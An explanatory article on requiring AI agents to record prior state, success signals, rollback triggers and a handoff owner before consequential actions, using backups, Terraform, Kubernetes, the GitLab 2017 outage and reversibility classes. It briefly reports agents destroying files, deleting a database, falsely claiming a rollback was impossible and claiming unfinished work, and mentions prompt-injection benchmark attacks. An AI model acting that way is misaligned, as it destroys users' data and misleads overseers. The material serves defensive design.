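# Requiring AI agents to write a recovery plan before they take consequential actions

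## What a recovery plan written before the action contains

A recovery plan is a record that an AI agent writes before it takes a consequential action, meaning one that changes something outside the agent and could cause serious loss if it is wrong. The record has four fields: the state of the affected system just before the action, the measurements that will show whether the action worked, the conditions under which the agent must reverse it, and the person who takes over if the reversal fails. Under the proposal, software between the agent and its tools blocks the action until the record exists. Engineers have written similar plans for their own changes to computer systems for decades. The proposal applies this practice to AI models that can delete records, change settings or cut off a service within seconds, often with nobody approving each step.

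### Permission to act and the ability to undo

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as which command to run, what message to send or which row to delete. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes agents that write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. It warns that less human oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wants.

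Access controls decide which calls go through by checking who is asking and what kind of operation the call requests. Neither fact determines what happens if the call is a mistake. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, an essay on agents that went wrong, points out that deleting a cloud server may cause permanent loss if nobody has a snapshot or backup of the customer data on it. With a recent snapshot, the same command under the same permission causes little more than a delay while the data is restored. Telling the agent to be careful doesn't make the data recoverable either. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses an incident in which the same access reached both a database and its recovery copies, and notes that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

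Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Cosmic, a software vendor, cites Anthropic research on agent use in which only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible and 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would still take about eight that nobody can undo, though many of those may be trivial.

### The four fields

The *prior state* is the condition of the affected system just before the action, saved in a form that someone can restore. It usually includes more than the one thing the agent means to change. For agents that modify themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and interfaces, the switches that turn features on and off, and any steps needed to convert stored data back. It also calls for a tested recovery procedure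 instead of an informal instruction to undo the change.

A *success signal* is a measurement, named in advance, that will show whether the action worked. The agent's own report that it has finished is a poor substitute. In Jarmak's study of 1,750 runs covering 50 coding tasks and four models, one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them. The signal also has to be available when the action happens. In *Change Management*, Newdigate proposed that GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, allow infrastructure changes only when its metrics platform was working.

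With signals alone, someone still has to decide during the trouble whether it is bad enough to reverse the action. A *rollback trigger* settles this beforehand by stating a condition under which the agent must reverse it. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, describes the situation a trigger should prevent. A routine change makes one part of a network unreachable, and it stays that way while the team debates whether to undo everything or repair the broken part. The University of Edinburgh's *What would you do if something went wrong* (2020) gives its staff the same reasoning. The plan is meant to spare them from working out what to do after something has failed, so they should invoke it early and take stock once things are stable.

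The last field names the *handoff owner*, the person or team who takes over when the agent must stop or its rollback fails. The owner must also be able to do the job. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "takeoverability" for whether a newly responsible person can identify the current baseline, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents and restore service. For example, an engineer who answers the phone immediately but doesn't have the database password would not meet this standard.

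### A plan for an online shop

Suppose that at 10:00 an agent moves an online shop's order database to a new table layout, a job that engineers call a migration. The shop takes 200 orders a minute. Before starting, the agent records this plan:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prior state | Snapshot of the order database at 10:00 |
| Success signal | Share of orders that fail; the normal rate is 0.5% |
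| Rollback trigger | Failures above 2% for three successive minutes |
| Handoff owner | A named database engineer, on call during the migration |

So in a normal minute, one order fails. The trigger is at least five failures a minute for three minutes in a row, so even if the new layout breaks something from the first order, a rollback can't happen before 10:03. By then, 600 orders have come in since the snapshot. If one in twenty failed, 570 succeeded, and restoring the snapshot would erase all 570 from the database along with the damage. Legitimate changes that other people make after the agent's action, like these orders, are called *later writes*.

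The shop also can't simply put its old program back, because the old program expects the old layout. GitLab's *Engineering Workflow* has developers follow a separate process before they revert a change that included a migration. If the migration has already run anywhere, they must discuss whether they need a second migration to undo it.

The shop will probably need two remedies. *Rollback* returns a system to a recorded earlier state, as when the engineer restores the 10:00 snapshot. *Compensation* is a further action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state, such as refunding a customer who paid for an order that then failed. Restoring the database has no effect on confirmation e-mails that customers have already read. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for describing undo in terms of consequences, citing the example of a programmer who reverts a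 file on one machine after the software containing it has gone out to users.

### Back-out plans, sagas and operator undo

IT departments call a recovery plan for a change a back-out plan. BCMpedia, a glossary for business-continuity managers, defines it as a plan of all the actions needed to restore service if a change fails or partly fails. The reversal may be partial, and in extreme cases the plan may only be an instruction to invoke the organisation's business-continuity plan. According to Advisera, a consultancy, the service-management standard ISO 20000 requires organisations to plan a remedy for unsuccessful changes, and ITIL, a widely used set of IT guidance, recommends one.

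People required to write a recovery plan have not always written a usable one. In a forum thread, *What Are Best Practices for MOP Backout Plans* (2016), a change manager complained that operations staff often wrote just "restore from backup" or "rollback changes". Nobody else could follow such a plan if the change failed while the person who made it was unavailable.

A longer document can have the same weakness. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Deployment, Installation, Back-Out, and Rollback Guide* (2023) covers a patch to billing software on 130 hospital systems. Its headings nearly match the four fields: criteria for backing out, authority to order it, the procedure, and a way of verifying the result. But the department wrote that the criteria were still "to be determined" and marked all six headings on rolling back data "Not Applicable". It told installers to make a backup and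 warned that this would not restore the system to its pre-patch condition, yet the back-out strategy a page later begins by loading that backup. The department's real strategy was to repair faults with another patch. That may well have been sensible for this software, but anyone checking only that each heading had text under it would have passed the guide.

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long database job into steps and supplying each with a compensating step that could undo it even after other people had kept working. To cancel an airline seat, for example, the program should subtract one from the current number of reservations rather than restore the number from before the booking, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. The shop's 570 orders raise the same difficulty. Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledged that one can follow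 a mistaken letter with a second letter, or stop payment on a cheque, but perhaps nothing can undo the firing of a missile. If a compensating step failed because of a bug, one of their answers was to hand it to a programmer, an early example of a handoff owner, to correct. They called this solution inelegant but practical.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) distinguishes compensation from rollback. Compensation leaves the database consistent, but perhaps not in the state it would have reached had the original transaction never happened. The paper's example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have prompted an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop needs a policy on whether to cancel the order, whether to keep the name, and whether to give a refund or store credit.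 A snapshot does not contain these decisions, so whoever writes the recovery plan must make them.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a way to give system operators something like a word processor's undo button. In the studies it cites, operator error caused roughly 20% to 50% of system outages, and restoring a backup after such an error lost any data that had arrived since the backup was made. Brown and Patterson built a three-stage method, Rewind, Repair and Replay, around an e-mail server. A program in front of the server logged each user's request as an intention (deliver this message, delete that one) before the server processed it. After a mistake, the operator returned the whole system to an earlier snapshot, fixed the fault, and had the undo program run the logged requests again on the repaired server. Mail that a badly configured spam filter had blocked would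 then be delivered. In the shop example, the same method would restore the 10:00 snapshot and then re-enter the orders that had come in since, provided that something had logged them outside the database.

The mail server's undo system worked, but rewinding was slow, averaging 590 seconds in a test with 10,000 simulated users. The storage system's built-in restore took about 8 seconds, but an operator could not reverse it. Replay ran at about 1.3 times the original request rate, so half an hour of peak traffic took around 23 minutes to replay. Messages that users had already read could also change or vanish, so the system put an explanation in the mailbox. Brown and Patterson chose not to attempt "unsending e-mail on the Internet". They also left tests with human operators for later, so their results show that undo was technically feasible for a mail server, but not how much it would have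 reduced outages.

Site reliability engineers, who run online services with the methods of software engineering, now routinely plan how to undo a change. GitLab's *Change Management* calls for a reviewed rollback plan before a risky change, and advises staff to make the change with several hours left in the working day for problems to surface. AWS wants teams to document and test the plan before deployment. It also lets them "fix forward", or repair the fault without rolling back, if a policy written in advance defines when this is allowed.

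### What changes when an agent acts

All of these practices assume people who work at human speed and know the place they work in. GitLab requires at least two weeks' notice for its riskiest planned changes, but an agent can think of a change and make it within the same minute. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, observe that agents write and evaluate candidate programs orders of magnitude faster than any human, and that automated deployment then spreads a wrongly accepted program quickly and at scale. They add that agents often lack the knowledge of a field or an organisation that experienced developers use to fill gaps in their instructions. The shop's database engineer might know, without any document, that the warehouse prints its packing lists from the order table at half past ten, but an agent knows this only if someone has written it down where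 the agent will look.

An agent can also be wrong about the state of the system. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, tried and failed to create a folder, continued as though the command had succeeded, and destroyed a user's files by moving them to the nonexistent folder. When asked to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that folder. In another case, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database and told its owner that a rollback was impossible, but the owner tried one and it worked. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to depend on controls outside the agent, since the error that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. The snapshot and the trigger in a recovery plan should therefore still work when the agent is wrong about what it has just done.

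Few agent systems have such machinery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that undoing outside effects such as payments or deletions is rarer still. Preparation has to come before the action because, according to the survey, rollback depends on a record, made at the moment of action, that links the action to what it affected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes building part of the plan into the tools. Every tool with a reversible effect would offer a compensating action, listed in the agent's manifest, the file that declares what the agent can do. Software could then call for the reversal directly, without waiting for a person to handle a ticket.

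Agents can write a detailed plan with almost no effort, which is an advantage over the operations staff who wrote "restore from backup". But a language model can fill four fields with plausible text whether or not the snapshot exists, so the first question about the proposal is whether anyone can make what the plan says true. For the shop, that means a snapshot that restores, a failure rate that rises when the migration has done harm, a trigger that fires while going back is still worthwhile, and an engineer who can take over. The second question is whether requiring the plan reduces harm. The requirement might stop agents from acting where there is no way to recover, or lead them to prepare one. It might also produce documents like the billing patch's guide, much faster than people could write them, and make people readier to let the agent go ahead.

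## Recording the prior state

The shop's recovery plan depends on a snapshot of the order database taken at 10:00. The snapshot is useful only if it contains the right data, is recent enough when the shop needs it, and loads quickly enough. The common ways of saving state differ in all three respects, and many changes need more than one method.

### File versions and snapshots

The simplest method keeps the old version of a file whenever something changes it. Programmers do this with version-control software such as Git. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for agents, which saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. Each checkpoint pairs the text the model was working from with a record of changes to the files in its working folder. Going back to a checkpoint reverts edited files, restores deleted ones and removes new ones. The saved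 copy of the files is never more than one decision old, but it covers only that folder. The system can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service. In the shop, it would save the agent's migration script but not the orders.

A snapshot captures everything on a disk or in a database at one moment. Storage systems can often take one quickly by leaving the existing data where it is and writing later changes elsewhere. Railway, a cloud host, keeps scheduled daily snapshots for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months, according to its customer guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. Customers can also take one by hand just before a risky change. Restoring a snapshot on Railway removes every newer one, so an engineer who goes back too far loses the later snapshots.

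*Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's handbook on site reliability engineering, reports on 19 efforts to recover lost data. The hardest involved slow corruption or deletion that went unnoticed until weeks or months after the faulty software was released. If the shop's migration drops the postcode from one order in a thousand and nobody notices for ten days, a snapshot that expired after six days can't be used to restore the missing data.

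An export writes the database's contents to an ordinary file. It is slower than a snapshot, but the file can be loaded almost anywhere. In Google's example, an export takes 40 minutes and a full backup of the underlying file system takes hours. Restoring probably takes about as long as copying.

Each of these methods copies one store, while most services use several. Suppose the shop keeps invoices as files and the database holds only links to them. If the shop restores the database to 10:00, an invoice file from 10:02 still exists, but nothing in the database links to it. Google warns that uncoordinated backups of related stores make such mismatches hard to sort out. It also says that a second live server does not make backups unnecessary. Replication, which keeps the second server identical to the first, also copies a mistaken deletion, probably before anyone can stop it.

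### Restoring a database to a chosen moment

A snapshot can only return the database to the time when someone took it. Many databases can do better because they already keep a log of every change, mainly so that they can recover from a crash. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, part of the manual for a widely used database, describes how to turn this log into a backup:

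1. An administrator copies the database's files. This is the base backup.
2. The server saves each completed piece of the log to separate storage.
3. To restore, the administrator loads the base backup and replays the log, stopping at any moment since that backup.

The shop could therefore return to 09:59:59, one second before the migration, but later orders would still be missing because replaying the log past that point would also repeat the migration. The method also can't restore a single table, only all the databases on a server. Railway works around this by building the restored database beside the original, which keeps running while someone copies the needed rows across. Settings files that administrators edit by hand aren't in the log, so an agent that changes one needs a separate copy.

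The saved log is always slightly out of date. PostgreSQL normally divides the log into 16-megabyte pieces and saves each piece only when it is full. If each order added 10 kilobytes, the shop would take about eight minutes to fill a piece, and losing the server just before then would mean losing about 1,600 orders. Administrators can make the server start a new piece at fixed intervals. According to the manual, a minute or so is reasonable. Much shorter intervals would waste storage, because every piece takes up 16 megabytes however little it contains. Administrators can also force a new piece immediately, which would be a sensible last step before a migration.

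All of this must be set up beforehand. The pieces must form an unbroken series from the base backup onwards, and Railway notes that a customer who turns the feature on today can't restore yesterday's state.

### Recovery point and recovery time

Engineers use two figures to limit the data loss and downtime a failure may cause. *RPO*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data after an outage. People usually state it as a length of time, so an objective of 15 minutes means the organisation can tolerate losing the last 15 minutes of data. *Recovery Time Objective*, from the storage industry association SNIA, defines its term as the maximum acceptable time for restoring applications and their data to a correct working state.

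Both are targets, and the real figures can be worse. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* advises an organisation with a 15-minute recovery point objective to back up at least every 15 minutes. That may not be enough if the backup is slow, because an export that starts every 15 minutes and takes 10 minutes to finish can leave the newest complete copy almost 25 minutes old.

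Suppose that the shop's migration goes badly wrong and deletes the order database at 10:03. At 200 orders a minute, the choice of copy makes a large difference:

| Copy available | Age at 10:03 | Orders missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly snapshot from 01:00 | 9 hours 3 minutes | 108,600 |
| Snapshot the agent took at 10:00 | 3 minutes | 600 |
| Base backup and log, saved every minute | Up to about 1 minute | Up to about 200 |

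If the 10:00 snapshot takes 40 minutes to load, the shop also turns away 8,000 orders while it is closed, though some of those customers will come back. Taking a fresh snapshot saves 108,000 recorded orders but doesn't reduce the number turned away. Restoring from the log loses the fewest recorded orders but may take the longest, because the server has to replay every change since the base backup. The person approving the migration needs to know how many recorded orders a restore would lose and how many new ones the shop would turn away, and a plan that lists only "snapshot taken" includes neither figure.

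### Terraform's configuration, state and plan

Agents also change servers, networks and access rules. Many teams manage these through infrastructure as code, which means describing them in text files that a tool compares with the real systems and applies. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is one such tool. A team writes a *configuration* that describes, for example, a database server of a certain size and a firewall rule that admits the shop's program. The team can keep every old version of this text in Git, but last week's version may not be a complete record of the prior state.

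Terraform needs a *state* file in addition to its configuration. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that the state links each name in the configuration to a real object, such as the server i-abcd1234. The state also stores a cached copy of each object's attributes and records which objects depend on which, so that Terraform can delete them in the right order.

Terraform makes a *plan* first and changes nothing until someone applies it. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current condition of the objects it already manages, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match. A saved plan includes a copy of the prior state from the time of planning, according to HashiCorp's *State*, so an agent could attach it to a recovery plan. The plan file needs protection, though, because it can contain passwords in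 readable form.

Terraform won't apply a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made. Each new version of the state has a higher serial number, and Terraform checks that the current number matches the one recorded in the plan before applying it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. The check doesn't detect changes that someone makes by hand in the cloud provider's console, because those changes don't alter the serial number.

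Suppose an agent deletes a shop's database server and the team applies last week's Terraform configuration. Terraform finds the server missing and proposes to add one. The cloud provider then creates a server with the same size and firewall rule, but the shop's orders are missing because the configuration and state file describe only the server, not the data stored on it. The next plan will show that no changes are necessary, so anyone relying on Terraform alone would conclude that recovery was complete. A configuration can tell the provider to build the new server from a snapshot, but only if someone has already taken one.

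*Drift* is a difference between the recorded infrastructure and what actually exists. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* demonstrates it with a server whose firewall rule allows remote logins on port 22. Someone working outside Terraform replaces that rule with one that admits traffic on port 8080. An ordinary apply would then try to restore the old rule. A "refresh-only" plan shows the difference and, if the user agrees, updates the state file without changing the server. At the shop, the manual change might be an emergency rule that an engineer added at 3:00 in the morning to block an attack. An agent that restored the recorded configuration at 10:00 would remove it. The agent should therefore record the prior state from the real objects just before it acts. Terraform reads these objects by default, but HashiCorp says that larger users often turn this off because querying every object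 is too slow, and Terraform then relies on cached attributes.

By default, Terraform keeps its state file in the folder where someone ran the tool, so an agent working on a fresh machine may not have it. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows that when the state is empty, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration. The agent could therefore propose a second copy of a system that is already running. HashiCorp recommends shared remote storage partly for this reason. If the file is permanently lost, someone must import each existing object into a new state file, using the object's identifier.

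An out-of-date state file is harder to spot because it looks valid. HashiCorp's guide *Terraform Enterprise recovery and restore* describes a case in which three runs have each added a virtual machine when the newest state file becomes corrupt. The administrator restores the previous version, which lists only two of the three running machines, so Terraform proposes to add another. If the team has set Terraform to apply plans automatically, it creates a duplicate during the outage. The guide recommends turning off automatic applying and importing the third machine by hand. The state file matters even more for Terraform's destroy command, which an agent has run on a live system, because the command tries to delete every object the file lists.

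### Kubernetes and continual correction

Terraform acts only when someone runs it, while Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, keeps making corrections. An operator declares a desired state, such as three copies of the shop's checkout program. Small programs called controllers watch the cluster and make changes that bring it closer to that state. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat. If a machine fails and one copy stops, a controller arranges for another. The cluster may never reach a stable state, and the design doesn't require it to.

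For a recovery plan, the agent should save the declaration of what should be running. A list of what was running at 10:00 is less useful, since controllers may have replaced some of it by 10:03. If the agent mistakenly changes the declared number of copies from three to zero, an engineer can restore the saved declaration and the controllers will start the programs again.

Saved configuration files won't bring back data. A program in Kubernetes gets disk space by making a claim, and the cluster can create a storage volume to meet it. Kubernetes' *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume* warns that, by default, deleting the claim also deletes a volume created this way. Declaring the claim again would produce a new, empty volume, much as Terraform would recreate a deleted database without its data. Under the alternative policy, "Retain", the volume survives and someone can recover its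 contents by hand. An agent can check which policy applies with one command before it deletes anything.

### A copy the agent cannot delete

An agent that can delete a database can often delete its backups, because one credential covers both. The incident that Jarmak discusses had this flaw, and on Railway, wiping a storage volume also deletes all of its backups. The copy of the prior state has to be stored somewhere the agent's credential doesn't work.

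In the shop, a separate service could take the snapshot at the agent's request and store it in another account. The agent would receive the snapshot's identifier but have no permission to delete or overwrite the snapshot, and the migration would not start if the service failed to take it. PostgreSQL's documentation similarly recommends that the archive command for its logs refuse to overwrite an existing file, in case an administrator sends two servers' logs to the same place. To protect against equipment faults, Google recommends keeping copies on different kinds of storage, since a bug in a disk driver is unlikely to damage tapes.

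Even a well-protected copy may not load, and the only way to find out is to restore it. In Railway's short drill, an engineer loads an export into a scratch database, compares the number of rows in each table with the live system, checks some recent entries, and records how long the restore took and how old the export was. These are the real recovery time and recovery point. Google Cloud goes further and calls for running the whole application on the restored data in a test environment, because a database can load perfectly and still not work with the programs that use it.

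An agent can't test a restore before every action. If a test restore of the 10:00 snapshot took 40 minutes, the shop would take another 8,000 orders during the test, and the agent would need a new snapshot. It seems more practical to rehearse the restore method on a schedule and quickly check before each action that the new snapshot exists, is complete and is about the expected size. These checks leave some risk that the snapshot is bad.

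### GitLab's database loss in 2017

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the best-known case of untested backups, which did not involve AI. The company deleted its main database and then discovered that almost none of its recovery methods worked.

GitLab.com ran on one main database server, with a second server receiving a continuous copy. On the evening of 31 January, heavy load made the second server fall behind. The main server had already discarded parts of the log that the second one still needed, and GitLab wasn't archiving the log, so engineers had to wipe the second server and copy the database across from scratch. The copying tool hung without any useful message. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer who suspected that earlier attempts had left stray files behind went to delete the second server's database directory again, but was logged in to the main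 server. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted.

GitLab had four recovery methods on paper:

| Method | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to cloud storage | The storage was empty |
| Daily disk snapshot, for loading into a test system | One nearly 24 hours old, plus one taken by hand about six hours earlier |
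| Daily snapshots by the cloud provider | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
| Copy on the second server | Engineers had already wiped it |

The daily export had been failing because it used version 9.2 of PostgreSQL's export program on a version 9.6 database. The system sent an e-mail after each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected these messages because they lacked the required authentication, so nobody knew. Staff had assumed that the other backup methods made the cloud provider's snapshots unnecessary. GitLab concluded that no one had regularly tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so.

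The six-hour-old snapshot existed only because an engineer had taken it at about 17:20 to get fresh data for a load test. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost a full day of data. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system's disks were slow. The test copy lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other systems of events, because GitLab removed them from test data to prevent accidental messages. Engineers recovered them from the original snapshot. They also raised the database's internal counters by 100,000 so that new records wouldn't reuse the numbers of lost ones. Service was back at about 18:00 on 1 February.

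GitLab permanently lost a little over six hours of database changes, from 17:20 until either 23:30 or midnight (its account gives both times). It estimated that this included 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately, and staff used it to recreate the lost projects in basic form, without their issues or merge requests (proposed code changes). The company then began taking hourly snapshots and started work on monitoring its backups, testing restores automatically and making someone responsible for protecting the data.

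A written recovery plan might not have helped much that night. The engineer could have listed all four methods in good faith, and might have recorded the prior state as "second server, already wiped". By checking the storage, the engineer would have discovered that the exports were missing.Going on to check the directory on the machine where the command was about to run would have revealed at least 300 gigabytes of live data instead of the few stray files the engineer expected.

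## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

GitLab could recover most of its data because a copy can replace a deleted database, but an e-mail can't be taken back once a customer has read it. The *gate*, the software between the agent and its tools that allows, refuses or escalates each action, must therefore determine before each call whether the action can be undone. If it can, the recovery plan should describe how. Otherwise, the plan can't contain a real rollback, and someone has to decide whether the action is still worth taking.

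### What tools declare about themselves

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. A program called a server offers the tools, and a host, such as a coding assistant, passes the agent's calls to them. A server can attach four hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, gives their meanings and the values a host should assume when they are missing:

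| Hint | Meaning when true | If missing, assume |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool may do more than add things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with unpredictable outside parties, as a web search does | True |

None of these hints shows whether an action can be undone. "Destructive" here is the opposite of "additive", which is a separate distinction. Posting a customer's address on a public page is additive, but it can't be undone once people have read the address. Overwriting a file is destructive, but it is easy to reverse if someone has kept the old version.

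Server authors often leave the hints out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found no hints on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Each server had hints on either all of its tools or none. A host that followed the cautious defaults would treat every unlabelled tool as possibly destructive, even one that only looks up the weather.

Hints can also be false, since nothing stops a server from marking a tool read-only when it deletes files. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires hosts to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, one of the protocol's creators asked, when reviewing the original proposal, how a host could use information it couldn't trust. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the code of 41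 open-source hosts and found that marking a tool destructive made no difference in 39 of them. Some of the 39 asked for approval regardless of the hint, and the others ignored it.

### Five classes of reversibility

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed classing actions directly by what recovery would take. Their Reversibility Classes run from R0 to R4. The examples below come from tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program:

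| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact recorded state | Saving a new version in Git | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
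| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing Git's list of changes waiting to be saved | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Changing rows with a database command | Never act alone |

Creating a table is R2 because deleting it can leave a small internal table behind, so the database doesn't return exactly to its earlier state. Changing rows is R4 because the tool makes the change permanent before reporting back, so a later "rollback" command can't undo it. A person can still approve an R4 action.

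The classes don't measure how bad a mistake would be. A mistaken payment of a million pounds is R2 if the bank would return it for a fixed fee, while a public post with a spelling mistake is R4. A gate that used only these classes would stop the post and might let the payment through on an approved budget. The gate needs a separate judgement of severity to decide which actions are consequential.

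R1 matters most for a recovery plan, because it lets an agent change something without asking first. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for it:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand records the prior state in full.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

The online shop's migration shows how hard it is to meet all three requirements. The 10:00 snapshot meets the first. If only the database engineer can load it, the migration fails the second and belongs in R3. Letting the agent restore the snapshot conflicts with keeping it out of the agent's reach, unless the storage service accepts restore requests from the agent. By 10:01, customers have placed orders and received confirmations that a restore would contradict, so the migration fails the third requirement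 regardless of the agent's permissions.

Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi classify actions with incidental notifications by whether the action itself can be undone. For example, if moving a meeting automatically e-mails the guests, the class depends on whether the agent can move the meeting back. They acknowledge that this boundary is unclear and that a reviewer who counted every notification would choose higher classes.

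### How the software assigns a class

One tool can belong in several classes, depending on the arguments the agent supplies when calling it. For example, a file editor changes nothing when the agent only asks for a preview. The classification software therefore starts with a base class for the tool's broadest effect, then checks an ordered list of rules for narrower uses. The first matching rule determines the class. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the software keeps the base class.

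A rule that lowers the class should describe a safe call exactly, not just check that dangerous words are absent. For example, a SQL database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. A rule that treated every SELECT command as R0 would misclassify the ones that make changes.

The software puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4, unless a trusted server supplies hints about the tool. If the hints mark the tool as read-only, the software puts it in R0. Otherwise, open-world tools go in R4, closed-world destructive tools in R3, and closed-world non-destructive tools in R1. No combination of hints gives R2, because the hints don't cover compensation.

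An organisation can also lower an action to R1 by saving the prior state first. Its declaration must name what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The software must receive confirmation that the copy was saved before it makes the call. If saving fails, the stricter class applies. The prior-state field of the recovery plan therefore directly affects what an agent may do without asking. For example, an agent could overwrite a private file on its own if the backup worked, but would have to ask if it failed.

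However, the software only checks that a confirmation has arrived. It doesn't make the copy or test a restore, so it would accept confirmation from a backup job that reported success after writing an empty file. Saving a file also can't lower the class of a payment or disclosure made in the same call.

### The registry, the review and the replay

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, but it counted the actions agents took rather than the tools available to them. Both findings can be true because an agent may read a thousand files before it sends one message. The registry doesn't measure how often agents do irreversible things, and its labels are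 still drafts.

For 481 of the tools, Waghmare and Sufi could compare the draft class with the class implied by the tool's own hints. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. If a gate required approval from R2 upwards, switching from the hints to the registry would add that requirement for 20 tools and remove it for 41. Ten tools in R4 had hints that converted to R0, meaning that their servers described them as read-only. The comparison can't show which label is right. All 13 R2 tools in it had to differ, because the hints can't express that class.

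Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, matching the draft class for 75 (50.7%). The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and these produced much of the disagreement, so the result isn't an error rate for the whole registry. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match to about 74%. Neither figure measures agreement with an independent reviewer, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI.

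The disagreement over R1 is more worrying than the overall figure because R1 is the class that lets an agent change things without asking. Sufi agreed with the draft on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, so the two ends of the scale seem fairly easy to recognise. But Sufi agreed on only one of the 31 tools in R1 and gave the other 30 a higher class. Some of the difference came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which are the second and third requirements for R1.

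The replay tested what a gate using the classes would have done in 2,158 recorded agent runs. The runs came from two benchmarks: AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. Waghmare and Sufi compared their gate with two simpler ones:

| Gate | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 |
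|---|---|---|
| Asks only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Asks before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes with session tracking | 1,904 | 29 |

The class-based gate did not reduce approval requests. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which produced 1,819 of the 1,904 requests, it requested approval exactly as often as the gate that stopped every write. Apparently, almost every change in those tasks was classed as R2 or above, where the class-based gate also requires approval. Saving the prior state first removed only one request from the harmless runs, because few of the recorded actions were changes to private files.

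The better score against attacks depends on session tracking. After an agent has read data, session tracking classifies as R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. All 11 additional attack actions involved web requests that could have carried data to an attacker. When Waghmare and Sufi treated those requests as ordinary reading, the gate stopped 18 attack actions, the same number as the gate that asked before every write. The 29 cases include only those in which the analysts could link a successful attack to a particular action.

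A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether a person would have approved the attack. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The analysts had to assign classes to the benchmarks' own tools, so the test didn't check the labels of the 536 tools in the registry.

### POLAR's search for a way back

An action's class indicates what kind of recovery should be possible, but a gate could also search for the actual steps. This idea is older than language models. In classical planning, a branch of AI that represents actions by their conditions and effects, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the earlier state. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, instead taught agents to estimate reversibility from experience. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*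 (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should avoid movements that might break its parts.

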